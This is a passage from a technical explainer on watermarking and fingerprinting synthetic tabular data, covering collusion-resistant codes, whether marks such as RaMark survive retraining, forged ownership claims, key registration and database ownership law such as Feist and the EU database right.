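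The code did little harm to the data. On three of the tables, it raised the average error of counting queries by at most 0.002 compared with unmarked synthetic data.

The broker in the example kept only 20,000 of 50,000 rows, a deletion of 60%, which is much larger than 5%. Suppose two paired clusters had 205 and 185 rows. After a random deletion of that size, they would have about 82 and 74, and the difference of 8 would have a standard deviation of about 10. Their order would reverse about one time in five. If all 32 pairs had the same gap, the result would contain six or seven errors on average, and the detector would usually fail to identify anyone. The owner can specify a larger deletion for the code to withstand, but this makes the table less accurate. None of the tests deleted a column, which a reseller could easily do.

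The researchers extended three other watermarks to 32 bits for comparison. TabularMark, which changes secret cells, also scored close to 1 before and after the edits. TabWak failed even on unedited tables. It was designed to give a yes-or-no answer, and dividing its starting numbers into 32 segments leaves very few for each bit.

FreqyWM identified every buyer on three unedited tables but none once those tables were edited, and it could not fit 32 bits into a fourth. *FreqyWM* (İşler, Cabana and colleagues, 2023) hides the mark in how often values occur. In one example, a list of website visits has 1,098 visits to YouTube and 537 to Instagram, and the key assigns this pair the number 129. The counts differ by 561, which leaves a remainder of 45 when divided by 129. The program deletes 23 YouTube visits and adds 22 Instagram visits, which makes the difference 516, or 4 × 129.

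In the 32-bit version, each bit depended on one such pair, so a small change in either count could destroy it. FreqyWM's own detector tolerates more change because it accepts small remainders and requires only that enough pairs pass. In a test on artificial data with 139 marked pairs, about 76% of the pairs still passed after changes of up to 90% in the counts. That figure overstates the mark's robustness, because the detector accepted remainders up to 4, so any pair with a divisor of 5 or less would pass automatically, and most of the divisors were small. İşler and colleagues suggest giving each buyer a separate set of pairs and looking up a leaked copy in an index, but the comparison did not test that approach.

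### When two buyers mix their copies

Buyers who work together have more ways to hide which of them leaked a copy. Boneh and Shaw explain in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* that these buyers can compare their copies, find the places where they differ and alter the identifying code there. TableMark generates new rows for each buyer, so buyers have no matching rows to compare, but they can still mix rows from their copies.

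Suppose the insurer's code is 1010 and the software company's is 1001, and the broker obtains both tables and takes half the rows from each. The size of each cluster in the mixture is then about the average of its sizes in the two copies. The codes agree on the first two bits, so those bits tend to survive. In the last two pairs, the gaps run in opposite directions and roughly cancel, so chance decides which cluster is larger. The code read from the mixture could be 1000, which might belong to an innocent customer.

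With 32-bit codes, the outcome depends on how many bits differ between the two colluders' codes. TableMark requires at least seven. If exactly seven differ and each of those has an equal chance of being 0 or 1, the resulting code is always within three bits of one colluder's code, so the detector still identifies a guilty buyer. If 12 differ, it identifies one of them only about 15% of the time. These figures assume that the gaps cancel exactly and that no other bits change. The researchers have not yet tested collusion.

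### Codes designed to resist collusion

Boneh and Shaw designed codes that can identify at least one colluder with a small chance of error. *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a small example for four buyers:

| Buyer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 000 | 111 | 111 |
| 3 | 000 | 000 | 111 |
| 4 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

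The seller finds the first block that consists mostly of 1s and accuses the buyer with that number. If buyers 2 and 3 combine their copies, they can alter only block 2, where their codes differ. The seller then accuses buyer 2 if they leave mostly 1s in that block, or buyer 3 if they leave mostly 0s, so the accused buyer is guilty in either case.

Such a short code can also lead to a false accusation. Buyers 1 and 3 could produce 001 011 111, and the seller would then accuse buyer 2. The full scheme makes this unlikely by using much longer blocks and keeping the order of the bits secret. The seller also accuses a buyer only if the share of 1s jumps sharply between neighbouring blocks. The scheme still cannot rule out errors. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) notes that Boneh and Shaw proved no binary code can do so once two buyers collude.

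Gábor Tardos introduced shorter codes in 2003. The seller secretly chooses a probability for each position in the code and uses it to decide at random whether each buyer gets a 1 or a 0 in that position. To trace a leak, the seller scores every buyer on how well their bits match the leaked code, giving rarer matches more weight. Colluders tend to score higher because the leaked bits came from their copies.

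Tardos codes are still long. *PSUM* (2017) gives their length as 100c² log(1/ε) bits, where c is the number of colluders and ε is the accepted chance of error. For two colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of error, that is about 5,500 bits. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* calculates that codes about five times shorter are usually enough. But TableMark needs two clusters for each bit, so even 1,100 bits would divide the hospital's 50,000 rows into at least 2,200 clusters of about 23 rows each. The gaps between such small clusters would be easy to destroy.

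At least one scheme for tables, *NCorr-FP* (Šarčević, Rauber and Mayer, 2025), uses Tardos codes. It marks a finished table by changing some of its values. For each value it marks, the program finds similar rows and picks a replacement that is either common or uncommon among them, depending on which bit of the code it is embedding. For a 63-year-old woman with high blood sugar, it might choose metformin for a 1 and a rarer drug for a 0. The program repeats each bit in many rows, and the detector recovers it by majority vote.

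The researchers tested the scheme on 32,560 real census records with 20 recipients, using three ways of combining copies:

| Colluders | Code length | Accusations that were correct | Colluders identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 512 bits | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,024 bits | 93–100% | 72–82% |
| 10 | 1,024 bits | 87–98% | 27–32% |

The results for two and three colluders are good, although each comes from only ten repetitions per method. With five colluders, up to 7% of accusations were against innocent recipients, which is too many for a seller that relies on the code alone.

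The method also accuses anyone whose score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all recipients. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three of the 20 recipients would exceed this threshold even for an unrelated table, so the owner must first establish that the table is marked. Even a close match may be weak evidence, since an innocent recipient's Tardos code agreed with the leaked code on about 75% of the bits. The detector also needs an identifier for each record to find the marked rows. The hospital's table has no such identifiers, and a thief could delete them from a table that did.

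Collusion codes are designed for buyers who leave alone the values on which their copies agree. *Collusion-Resilient Probabilistic Fingerprinting Scheme for Correlated Data* (2020) warns that Boneh and Shaw's detection method fails if colluders also change some of those values and use relationships within the data to find marks. These codes also don't protect a buyer from a dishonest seller. The hospital knows the insurer's code, so it could leak a table containing that code and blame the insurer. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* proposes a protocol to prevent this, in which the seller need not know the buyer's code.

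### Different copies give different results

Giving researchers different copies makes results harder to reproduce, especially for small groups. Suppose 5,000 patients in each copy take a drug and about 10% of them are readmitted. The readmission rates in two independently generated copies would typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points, or about 6 points if only 50 patients took the drug. TableMark keeps the cluster sizes similar, which may reduce these differences somewhat. Even so, an effect that is statistically significant in the university's copy may not be in the insurer's, even if both analyze their data correctly.

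Copies made by editing one table are more similar to each other. When Šarčević and colleagues selected half of the census records for marking, about 98% of the values stayed unchanged. Models trained on the marked records were at most 1.6 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the originals. But because these copies share most of their values, colluders can compare them row by row.

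The quality of the copies can also differ. In TableMark, the first buyer's code keeps the original order of the cluster sizes, while every other code reverses at least seven pairs. NCorr-FP avoids a similar imbalance by using the secret key to flip about half the bits before marking, so that a buyer whose code has many 0s doesn't receive more of the uncommon values.

To make a result repeatable, the university could name the version of the table it used. The hospital could keep that version and run the university's program on it when a journal asks. Sending the university's copy to a reviewer would be simpler, but that copy contains the code that identifies the university, so if it leaked from the reviewer's computer, the hospital would trace it to the university.

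## Whether a watermark survives retraining

The broker can remove a watermark without editing any rows through a retraining attack, in which it trains its own generator on the hospital's table and sells the new generator's output. None of the rows on sale would come from the hospital, although its data would have shaped all of them. The attack takes little computing time. In the tests for *RaMark*, training a diffusion model on the larger of two public tables took 16 minutes on a desktop computer.

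### Why retraining erases most watermarks

A new generator learns the broad shape of a table, such as how common high blood sugar is and how it varies with age, but it usually misses fine detail. If the rows carry the green-list watermark of He and colleagues, the generator learns that many patients have blood sugar readings near 8 mmol/L but smooths over the preference for certain intervals 0.0015 mmol/L wide. In MUSE, a row's score depends on a hash of exact values, so a reading of 8.1 might score 1 and a reading of 8.2 might score 0. There is no trend for the generator to learn, and about half of its new rows score 1. TabularMark also fails, because its detector looks for particular edited cells that the new table doesn't contain.

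MUSE might leave a trace in coarse columns, where selection can make some combinations of values more common. A generator trained on this data could learn those distorted frequencies, which also mislead researchers, and the watermark would then survive.

TableMark stores its code in cluster sizes. A generator can learn these sizes, but even a perfect one draws its rows at random, so two paired clusters with 186 and 204 rows would swap order almost one time in five. That would damage the code about as much as the broker's deletion of 60% of the rows, and the detector would usually fail.

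In *TableMark*'s tests, retraining cut tracing accuracy to zero for all four schemes. A milder attack encoded each row, added 5% noise and decoded it again, so each new row stayed close to an old one and usually remained in the same cluster. TableMark still identified the right buyer every time after this attack.

### How RaMark plants a wave

RaMark, published in July 2026, puts the mark in a broad relation between numeric columns, so a generator that copies the table faithfully should copy the mark too. Researchers call such a mark radioactive, a term from *Radioactive data* (2020), which traced marked images through the classifiers trained on them.

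The owner's key includes two secret combinations of columns. Suppose the hospital's table also had blood pressure, and the hospital had rescaled both measurements to a standard deviation of 1. The combinations might be:

- u = 0.6 × blood sugar + 0.8 × blood pressure
- v = 0.8 × blood sugar − 0.6 × blood pressure

To test a suspect table, the detector goes through these steps:

1. It calculates u and v for every row.
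2. It sorts the rows into narrow bins by u and averages v within each bin.
3. It measures how strongly these averages rise and fall at a secret frequency, using a method from astronomy for unevenly spaced observations.
4. It calculates the probability that noise alone would produce a wave at least that strong. The detection score is 1 minus this probability.

Each bin needs enough rows to average out the differences between patients, but a bin that is too wide hides the wave. On the larger test table, the score was 1.00 with bins of about 86 rows, 0.26 with bins of four rows, and 0.14 with bins of about 280 rows.

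The owner adds the wave while a diffusion model generates the rows. At each denoising step, the model draws the next version of the row from a bell curve around a mean that its network predicts. RaMark compares the row's v with the target, sin(2πωu), where ω is the secret frequency, and shifts the mean slightly to bring the two closer. The trained network stays the same. A strength setting controls the size of the shifts. Larger shifts make the wave easier to detect but the data less useful. The extra calculation made sampling about 10% slower.

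Two theorems support the idea that a faithful copy keeps the wave. Both use a distance between two tables, defined as how far, on average, the rows of one would have to move to turn it into the other. The first theorem shows that if this distance is small, the tables' sequences of bin averages are probably similar. The second shows that similar sequences probably contain waves of similar strength. The green list has no such guarantee, because moving every blood sugar reading by 0.003 mmol/L could erase it while hardly changing the distance.

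The theorems do not guarantee survival in practice. Each gives an upper limit on the probability that something goes wrong, but with the figures for the larger test table, about 700 bins of 86 rows, the combined limit is far above 1, which rules nothing out. *RaMark* also concludes that an attacker can't suppress the wave without making the data less useful. This does not follow, because the researchers only accepted waves that lowered utility by 0.01 or less, so an attacker who could remove the wave alone would lose almost nothing. The wave is safe only as long as the attacker doesn't know where it is and uses a generator that copies it.

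### How well the wave survived

The researchers tested RaMark on a particle physics table with 28 columns and a house price table with 16, and put the wave in a quarter of the columns. They compared it with seven other methods, including the green list, TabularMark, TabWak and MUSE, and tuned each to give the strongest mark that lowered utility by no more than 0.01. They also simulated a service with 100,000 data owners, each with a different key. The detector tried every key on every table and kept the highest score, so an unmarked table had 100,000 chances to match by accident.

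| Generator used for retraining | Physics: utility (0.704 before) | Physics: RaMark's AUC | Houses: utility (0.610 before) | Houses: RaMark's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.685 | 1.00 | 0.598 | 1.00 |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 0.680 | 0.98 | 0.590 | 0.98 |
| CTAB-GAN+ (GAN) | 0.639 | 0.82 | 0.481 | 0.80 |
| TVAE (VAE) | 0.605 | 0.79 | 0.470 | 0.79 |

The other methods' AUCs were all between 0.50 and 0.60. Each figure comes from 50 marked and 50 unmarked tables, so a useless detector could reach about 0.61 by chance. Faint traces of the other marks may still have survived, because the best of 100,000 unrelated keys typically reaches a z-score above 4, which would hide a weaker match. A hospital that tested only its own key could use a lower threshold.

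A separate test compared the right key's score with the best score from 99,999 wrong keys. On the physics table, RaMark's AUC was 0.97 or higher after retraining with diffusion models and just under 0.8 with the older generators. If retraining had erased a mark completely, the right key would almost never score highest and the AUC would be close to 0. Two rival methods scored close to 0, but the other five scored about 0.5, which *RaMark* does not explain, though tied scores are one possible cause. RaMark's lead is large enough that these unexplained scores probably don't change the ranking, but they make the rivals' tracing figures hard to interpret.

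The results are also too few to support an accusation. Even if a detector flags none of 50 unmarked tables, its false positive rate could still be almost 6%. All the unmarked tables came from one type of generator, trained on the same two datasets. Tables from other sources may have regular patterns of their own, such as when people round their ages to the nearest ten, and nobody has measured how often these patterns resemble a planted wave.

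Neither table was clinical or financial. RaMark also needs at least two continuous columns, and only blood sugar clearly qualifies in the hospital's actual table. Adding blood pressure would meet the minimum, but with two columns a single secret angle determines both combinations, so an attacker could try thousands of angles to look for a wave. The hospital would be safer with many numeric columns.

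### A mark for categories

An earlier method covers the columns that RaMark can't use. In *Watermarking Generative Categorical Data*, Gu, He and Cheng (2024) divide the columns into two groups. In a small random share of rows, they replace the values in one group with values chosen by a secret hash of the other group's values. The hospital might use age group, sex and readmission to set the medication listed in 5% of its patient records. Some combinations would become more common, and a new generator could learn them.

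The test by Gu and colleagues does not establish that their watermark survived retraining, although they report that it did. They marked 5% of a simulated table with 5,000 rows and five columns, trained TabSyn on it and generated 4,500 new rows. After the detector removed the expected effect of the key, the result was close to the original table, and much closer than randomly generated distributions were. An unmarked synthetic copy of the same table would very likely have passed too, because it would also resemble the original far more than a random distribution does. A convincing test would have to show that the right key fits the new rows better than wrong keys do.

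### Attacks that nobody has tried on RaMark

RaMark appears to have no independent replication and no published attack, but research on images suggests how one might work. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) trained new models on watermarked images. The existing watermarks disappeared when the new diffusion model compressed images before learning from them, as most good ones do, but could carry over when the model worked directly on the pixels. Both diffusion models in the RaMark test work directly on the columns. The broker could easily use TabSyn, which compresses each row first and was not in the test. RaMark did worst against TVAE, which also compresses rows, although TVAE copied the data less well in general.

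Some watermarks can survive compression. *SERUM* (2026) describes an image watermark that its detector found in 52% to 97% of cases after retraining, at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate depended on the new model and the training method. *BitMark* (2025) reports a detection rate of 99.7% at the same false positive rate for a different kind of image generator, when the new model had the same design as the old one.

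The broker could also dilute the mark by mixing the hospital's rows with other data before training. If half of the rows had no wave, the wave in the bin averages would be about half as high, and its measured strength, which depends on the square of the height, would fall to about a quarter. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) studied dilution in text in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*. They rewrote fictional documents with a watermark, mixed them with ordinary text and trained a language model on the mixture. Detection was only slightly better than chance when the model was trained once on a small marked set, and perfect when it was trained many times on a large one.

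They also found that one key gave higher scores than another even on models that had never seen marked text, so its owner could have accused an innocent developer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore rank the owner's key against up to a million random keys on the same model. This makes the test valid on average across keys, but a particular key can still score too high, so they suggest that owners test keys on unmarked data and discard any that score too high. The hospital could do both with RaMark in little computing time, since checking one key against the physics table took about 0.02 seconds.

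*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that no watermark can both resist removal and avoid false alarms if an attack effectively randomises more than half of its encoded bits. The proof does not settle whether the same limit applies to RaMark, whose watermark is a wave rather than a string of bits.

### What retraining costs the attacker

TableMark is not designed to resist retraining, on the grounds that the attack seriously damages the data. *TableMark* reports utility losses above 30% on all four of its tables and 50% on two of them. The RaMark tests seem to contradict this, since retraining with diffusion models lowered utility by only 2% to 3%.

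Most of the disagreement comes from what the percentages refer to. *TableMark* reports how much the performance gap grows between a model trained on synthetic data and one trained on the original data. On its Electric table, the gap in AUC grew from 0.017 to 0.024, or about 40%. If the model trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.950, retraining would lower the AUC of the model trained on synthetic data from 0.933 to 0.926, a drop of less than 1%. The gaps on two other tables were also small, growing from 0.008 to 0.012 and from 0.009 to 0.021.

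The fourth table, Beijing, degraded more. Its gap in prediction error rose from 0.108 to 0.223, and the error in counts of broad groups rose from 6% to 18%, compared with a rise from 5.5% to 6.9% on Electric. The loss of quality therefore depends on the table and how the customer uses it. A company that trains a readmission model on the broker's new rows may notice no difference, while a researcher who counts patients could get noticeably worse answers.

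The choice of generator also affects whether a watermark survives. The older generators in the RaMark tests weakened the wave, but they lowered utility by 9% to 14% on the physics table and by more than 20% on the house table. Better generators reduce the utility lost in an attack, which puts owners who use the other methods at greater risk. They should also copy a planted wave more accurately, so RaMark's watermark may survive better as generators improve.

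### Is a planted relation acceptable in research data?

RaMark's wave is a false relation between columns that the owner adds on purpose. The tests measured its harm only by the accuracy of one prediction task per table, and *RaMark* does not report the wave's height. By a rough calculation, in a table of 20,000 rows, a wave only about 6% as high as the standard deviation of v would be enough to stand out clearly among 100,000 keys. If v were mostly blood sugar, that would be a shift of about 0.2 mmol/L. But the new generator also has to learn the wave, which may require a higher one.

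An analysis that fits a straight line would mostly miss the wave, because its rises and falls cancel out. Researchers who look for curves or thresholds are more likely to mistake it for a real effect. Someone looking for the blood sugar level above which blood pressure starts to climb might find the wave instead. In a large table the wave could be statistically significant, since the detector relies on the same evidence. Few researchers would happen to study the secret combinations in a table with many columns, but the chance is higher when there are only two or three.

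The harm is easier to see in categorical columns. If the hospital used Gu and colleagues' method on 5% of its 50,000 rows, the hash would determine the medication listed for 2,500 patients. Those with the same age group, sex and readmission status would all be listed with the same drug, and a researcher could mistake this for a real prescribing habit.

Watermarks can also create correlations by accident. Zhao and colleagues prove that TAB-DRW can change the correlations between columns, even though it preserves their averages. For example, if TAB-DRW had to change half of the rows at its usual setting in a table with three unrelated columns for age, blood sugar and blood pressure, the last two would gain a correlation of about 0.23. The effect is much weaker in wider tables. In tests on five wider tables, the score for preserving correlations fell by at most 0.008.

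A watermark can survive retraining only if it changes something in the data that a generator can learn. If a mark left the distribution of the data completely unchanged, as Cui and Bi intend STAMP to do in large tables, a generator would learn the same thing from the marked table as from an unmarked one, and retraining would erase the mark.

A watermark might survive retraining even if it changes the text only subtly. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three text watermarks carried over to a language model trained on marked output. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), models had more trouble learning watermarks that distorted the text less, but still learned them to some degree. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider it an open question whether a watermark can be learnable yet impossible to notice without the key.

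A small wave may be acceptable in a table that customers use to train commercial models or test software, since it makes copies traceable. Researchers need to know about it. The hospital could tell them which columns contain a planted relation without revealing the key, and offer to rerun their analyses on an unmarked table, much as the Census Bureau reruns analyses on its confidential records. It could also give researchers a version without the wave, but if that version leaked, the broker could train its generator on it.

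## What a detected watermark proves about ownership

When a data marketplace scans many tables for the hospital's watermark, most matches can be false even if the detector finds every copy. If 10 of 10,000 tables are copies, a false positive rate of 5% adds about 500 false matches, so only about 2% of matches are real. A rate of 0.1% adds about 10, so about half are real. *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection* (2025) states that a low false positive rate "guarantees the reliability of watermark assertions", but when copies are rare, many matches can be false even at a low rate.

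### How low the error rate has to be

Ngo and colleagues count a table as marked if its p-value, the probability that unmarked data would score at least as high, is below 5%. Three of their four marked public datasets would also pass a 0.1% threshold. The fourth, on Boston house prices, had a p-value of 0.7%, and a threshold loose enough to detect its watermark would also flag about 70 unrelated tables in the marketplace's scan.

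To be 95% confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester has to run it on about 3,000 unmarked tables without a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues generated 100 unmarked tables and resampled their rows to make 100,000 tables. On online shopping data, the threshold for a 0.1% rate was a z of 3.34, whereas the usual bell-curve formula gives 3.09. A detector using the formula's threshold would have had a false positive rate of roughly 0.2%, twice the intended rate.

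A small error in the baseline matters more in a large table. In the unmarked shopping rows, an average of 2.03 signs per row agreed with the key, compared with the 2.00 expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues measured and corrected for this difference. A detector that assumed 2.00 would give an unmarked table with 20,000 such rows a z-score of about 4. The hospital runs the same risk if it measures its baseline on its own generator's output and then tests someone else's table.

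Testing a table for many owners' watermarks increases the chance of a false match, just as comparing it with many buyers' codes does. With 1,000 owners and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, about 63% of unmarked tables will match at least one owner. Two owners can also end up with the same key. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tests registries for images, audio and video. It includes an audio watermark with only 65,536 possible keys, and when 200 files were given random keys, two received the same one.

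Zhao and colleagues tested whether five keys for their table watermark, TAB-DRW, could be mistaken for one another. In 95 of 100 combinations of dataset and keys, the wrong key never matched in 1,000 trials. In the worst combination, it matched seven times at a threshold of z = 6, which scores following a normal distribution should reach by chance about once in a billion trials. Those tables carried another owner's watermark, so calibrating a detector only on unmarked tables would not reveal these false matches.

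A match is much stronger evidence when the hospital already has reason to suspect a particular table. If the table had a 50% chance of being a copy before the test, a match on a test with a 0.1% false positive rate raises that chance to 99.9%. After a blind scan, the marketplace should first look for other evidence, such as rows that also appear in the hospital's stored release.

### When two keys fit the same table

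A pattern can be present in a table without belonging to the person who presents the key, although *Data Taggants* (2024) calls data watermarks "proofs of ownership". Craver, Memon and colleagues (1998) showed in *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* that a rival can produce a counterfeit watermark for a file that somebody else has already marked.

The broker can forge an original by working backwards from the released file. Suppose the hospital's original has a blood sugar reading of 8.0, and the hospital adds a secret change of 0.1 and releases 8.1. The broker picks its own secret change, say −0.2, and subtracts it from 8.1 to get 8.3. It then claims that it made the released value by adding −0.2 to an original of 8.3. If it does this for every marked cell, its claim fits the released table as well as the hospital's does. A detector that compares a table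 with a claimed original, as TabularMark does, can't distinguish the genuine original from the forged one.

The broker can make a false claim against the green-list watermark of He and colleagues without having an original. If it may present any list of green intervals as its key, it can look at the values first and choose the interval in each pair that contains more values. For 1,000 evenly spread readings and 1,000 pairs, about 836 readings would be green, which gives a z of about 21 on a table that nobody has marked. On the hospital's marked table, one interval in each pair is empty, so the broker would recover the hospital's own list.

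STAMP, which stores a secret number for every value, is just as vulnerable to forgery. Anyone can take a released table, choose numbers that STAMP's detector would accept and present them as the key. Cui and Bi mention forged watermarks as a danger but do not test their method against them.

If every key must be a short seed for a fixed program, the broker can't choose intervals one by one but can still try many seeds. About one seed in 1,000 will pass a test with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues needed roughly 0.003 seconds to run the green-list test on 1,000 rows, so finding a passing seed would take about three seconds. Reaching a z of 6 would take about a billion seeds, or about a month on one processor and less than an hour on 1,000 processors.

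The broker could also add a real second watermark. Zhao and colleagues marked tables with TAB-DRW and then marked them again with a different key. The first key still gave z-scores between 24 and 53 on tables of 5,000 rows, so the owner's mark survived, but the broker's mark would be detectable too. Ratakonda, Dugad and Ahuja point out in *Digital Image Watermarking* that a mark nobody can erase does not necessarily establish ownership.

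Suppose a broker adds its own watermark to a hospital's watermarked dataset and claims to own it. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such a dispute depends on who can produce both the unmarked original and a version with only one mark. The hospital has both, while the broker's version contains two marks. This evidence settles the dispute only if the hospital can also show that its files are older, because the broker may present a forged original.

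### Forging a mark through a new generator

A forger has the opposite aim and wants worthless data to pass as the hospital's, so its mark must appear in rows that the hospital never released. Ngo and colleagues showed that a forger can fake the green-list watermark by copying decimals from a marked table. Zhao and colleagues tested a different method on TAB-DRW, training a new TabSyn model only on marked tables and running the detector on its output at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 5,000 rows, the detector reported a watermark in 74% and 79% of tables for the two datasets with mostly continuous columns, and in 3% to 13% for the other three.

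Judging by the average scores and their spread, only about 2% and 7% of the tables from the two vulnerable datasets would have passed the stricter threshold of z = 6. Zhao and colleagues treat these matches as forgeries, but an owner who wants a mark to survive retraining would count them as successes. The same match could mean that the broker is selling the hospital's rows, is selling output from a generator trained on them, or has deliberately put the hospital's mark on its own data.

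### Registering the key before release

Accused parties also have a reason to forge watermarks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forging the Unforgeable*, studied watermarked image datasets whose owners test whether a suspect model has learned the mark. Their forged marks differed from the originals but generally passed the same test about as well. An accused developer could present a forged mark and argue that the owner's test result proves nothing. Li and colleagues note that most public datasets are released through a simple link, which leaves no reliable record of when the owner created the mark.

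The remedy is to fix the key before anyone outside has seen the table. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a procedure for fingerprints in language models, which the hospital could adapt:

1. The hospital combines its key with a long random number and computes a hash of the two.
2. A trusted time-stamping service records the hash and the date. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the key and checking the guess against the hash.
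3. The hospital releases the marked table.
4. In a dispute, the hospital reveals the key and the random number to an examiner, who recomputes the hash, checks the date and only then runs the test.

The broker could still take the hospital's table, find a seed that fits and register it before starting a dispute. So the examiner has to compare the registration dates with the date of the hospital's release, and a key registered after the release should be treated as weak evidence.

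The registration also has to cover the test. Otherwise the hospital could try several thresholds or sets of columns and report the best result. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on marking AI models, recommends that each claimant commit in advance to the key, the detection program, the threshold and the method for measuring the baseline. An independent auditor then runs the test, and nobody may adjust it, search for other keys or leave out failures.

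A registry must also limit how many keys each claimant can use. If the broker registered a million keys in advance, the highest-scoring one would probably reach a z-score of nearly 5 on the hospital's table by chance. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes a scheme for chip layouts that links one key to each design and sets the threshold for that key alone.

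These measures depend on a registry that doesn't backdate entries and keeps its records for as long as someone might dispute who owns a dataset. They don't help an owner who forgets to register, because the broker could mark the table, register its own key first and have the earlier date. Technical substitutes for a registry have a poor history. According to *Watermarking schemes provably secure against copy and ambiguity attacks*, Craver and colleagues proposed two systems that tied the watermark to a hash of the original file, and attackers broke both.

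Registration may also leave a dispute unresolved. Under the auditing rules in the paper on marking AI models, the auditor finds in a claimant's favour only if only that claimant passes. If the broker registers a key, adds its mark to the hospital's table and resells the table, both keys pass and the auditor reports that the result is inconclusive. The hospital would then need other evidence, such as a dated copy that contains only its own mark. Even a successful claim does not settle who legally owns the data under these rules.

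### Checking the result without seeing the key

An examiner who receives the key could leak it, and anyone who obtained it could then remove or forge the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this risk. With a public-key watermark, anyone can detect the mark, but only the holder of a private key can add it. In a zero-knowledge test, the owner proves mathematically that the mark is present without revealing anything that would help someone remove it.

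Researchers have built versions of the zero-knowledge approach for text and images. *PVMark* (2025) lets the owner of a text watermark prove that they ran the detector correctly with the key they had committed to. *VOW* (2026) also hides the text from the detection service. A similar design for tables could let a bank test a purchased file without showing the seller which records it holds. *PP-Mark* (2026) lets anyone use public information to check an image's detection score and the accompanying proof.

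Such a proof can rule out a misreported score or a switched key, but it can't correct a baseline that doesn't suit the table or show who first created the rows.

### The false entries in a telephone directory

In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court decided a case in which the owner of a dataset had planted hidden marks and found them in a rival's product. Rural Telephone Service published a telephone directory for its area in Kansas. It refused to license its listings to Feist Publications, which used them without permission in a larger directory covering 11 areas. According to the opinion, 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious entries that Rural had inserted to detect copying.

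The four fictitious entries were excellent evidence that Feist had copied Rural's directory, because Feist could not have found invented subscribers through its own research. Rural won in the lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co*. The Court held that copyright requires originality, meaning independent creation with at least a little creativity. Effort spent gathering facts does not create copyright, and an alphabetical list of subscribers was too ordinary to qualify.

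Unlike the entries in a directory, the rows of a synthetic table are not facts about real people. But US copyright also requires a human author, and the contractor did not choose any of the 50,000 combinations of age, medication and blood sugar. The hospital might be able to claim copyright in an original selection or arrangement of columns, though five standard clinical columns leave little room for creativity. The owners of the face photographs on Kaggle had an easier copyright claim, since photographs normally have human authors.

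### Obtaining data and creating it

CMS's *Database rights* explains that EU Directive 96/9/EC gives a separate database right to makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. This right seems to reward the work that the US court refused to protect, but the European Court of Justice interpreted it narrowly in 2004.

The British Horseracing Board kept a database of races and runners that cost about £4 million a year to assemble. According to 5RB's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd*, the bookmaker William Hill had a licence to use the information in its betting shops, and the board sued when William Hill began using the data online. In *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, the court held that "obtaining" means seeking out and collecting existing independent materials, so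 money spent on creating the materials does not count. Out-Law reported that England's Court of Appeal applied the ruling in 2005 and found that drawing up the list of horses in a race, and the checks involved, did not qualify.

On this reasoning, a synthetic table is unlikely to qualify for the database right, because training TabSyn and sampling 50,000 rows creates data rather than collecting existing data. Replacing 412 contradictory rows before release looks like a check made during creation, so it probably wouldn't count either. The hospital has a better argument for its real records, which contain information about existing patients, though a court might regard some measurements as data that the hospital created. A company that spent heavily on finding and collecting other people's synthetic tables might have a stronger claim to its collection than the makers have to the individual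 tables. The ruling predates modern generators, and a court could still treat their output differently from a racing board's data.

### Who could claim the hospital's table

Trade secret law may suit the hospital better. In the US and the EU, it protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The licence's ban on sharing would help the hospital's case, and a watermark could help show that the broker's rows came from a licensed copy. The hospital would also have to show that the broker acquired or used the rows improperly. Its case would be weaker if the table had already circulated openly.

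A contract can restrict use even if nobody has a property right in the rows. The hospital could sue the insurer for breaking the licence, but the broker never signed it. The contract between the hospital and the contractor matters too, because several parties could claim the same table:

| Possible claimant | Possible basis for a right | What a matching watermark could add |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, which held the source records | Licence terms, trade secrecy, perhaps a database right in the real records | Evidence that the rows came from its release, if it held the key |
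| The developer of the generator | Copyright in the program, or terms of use that cover its output | Evidence that somebody used the developer's service, if the service marks all output |
| The contractor who ran the generator | Its contract with the hospital, or copyright in any creative choices it made | A link to a particular run, if the contractor's logs connect the key to it |

TabSyn's developers would normally have no claim to the hospital's rows merely because the contractor used their public code. The contractor's claim is more plausible, and a successful watermark test might support it against the hospital if the contractor chose the key and the contract doesn't mention the output. The hospital can avoid this by stating in the contract who owns the rows, who holds the key and whether the contractor may keep a copy.

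### What the owner still has to show

Detecting a watermark does not show that the data is accurate. If the broker reversed a third of the readmission outcomes but left the blood sugar column alone, a watermark in that column would score the same. A mark that survives heavy editing is poor evidence that the rows are unaltered, so a customer who wants to rely on the numbers should also check the hospital's digital signature.

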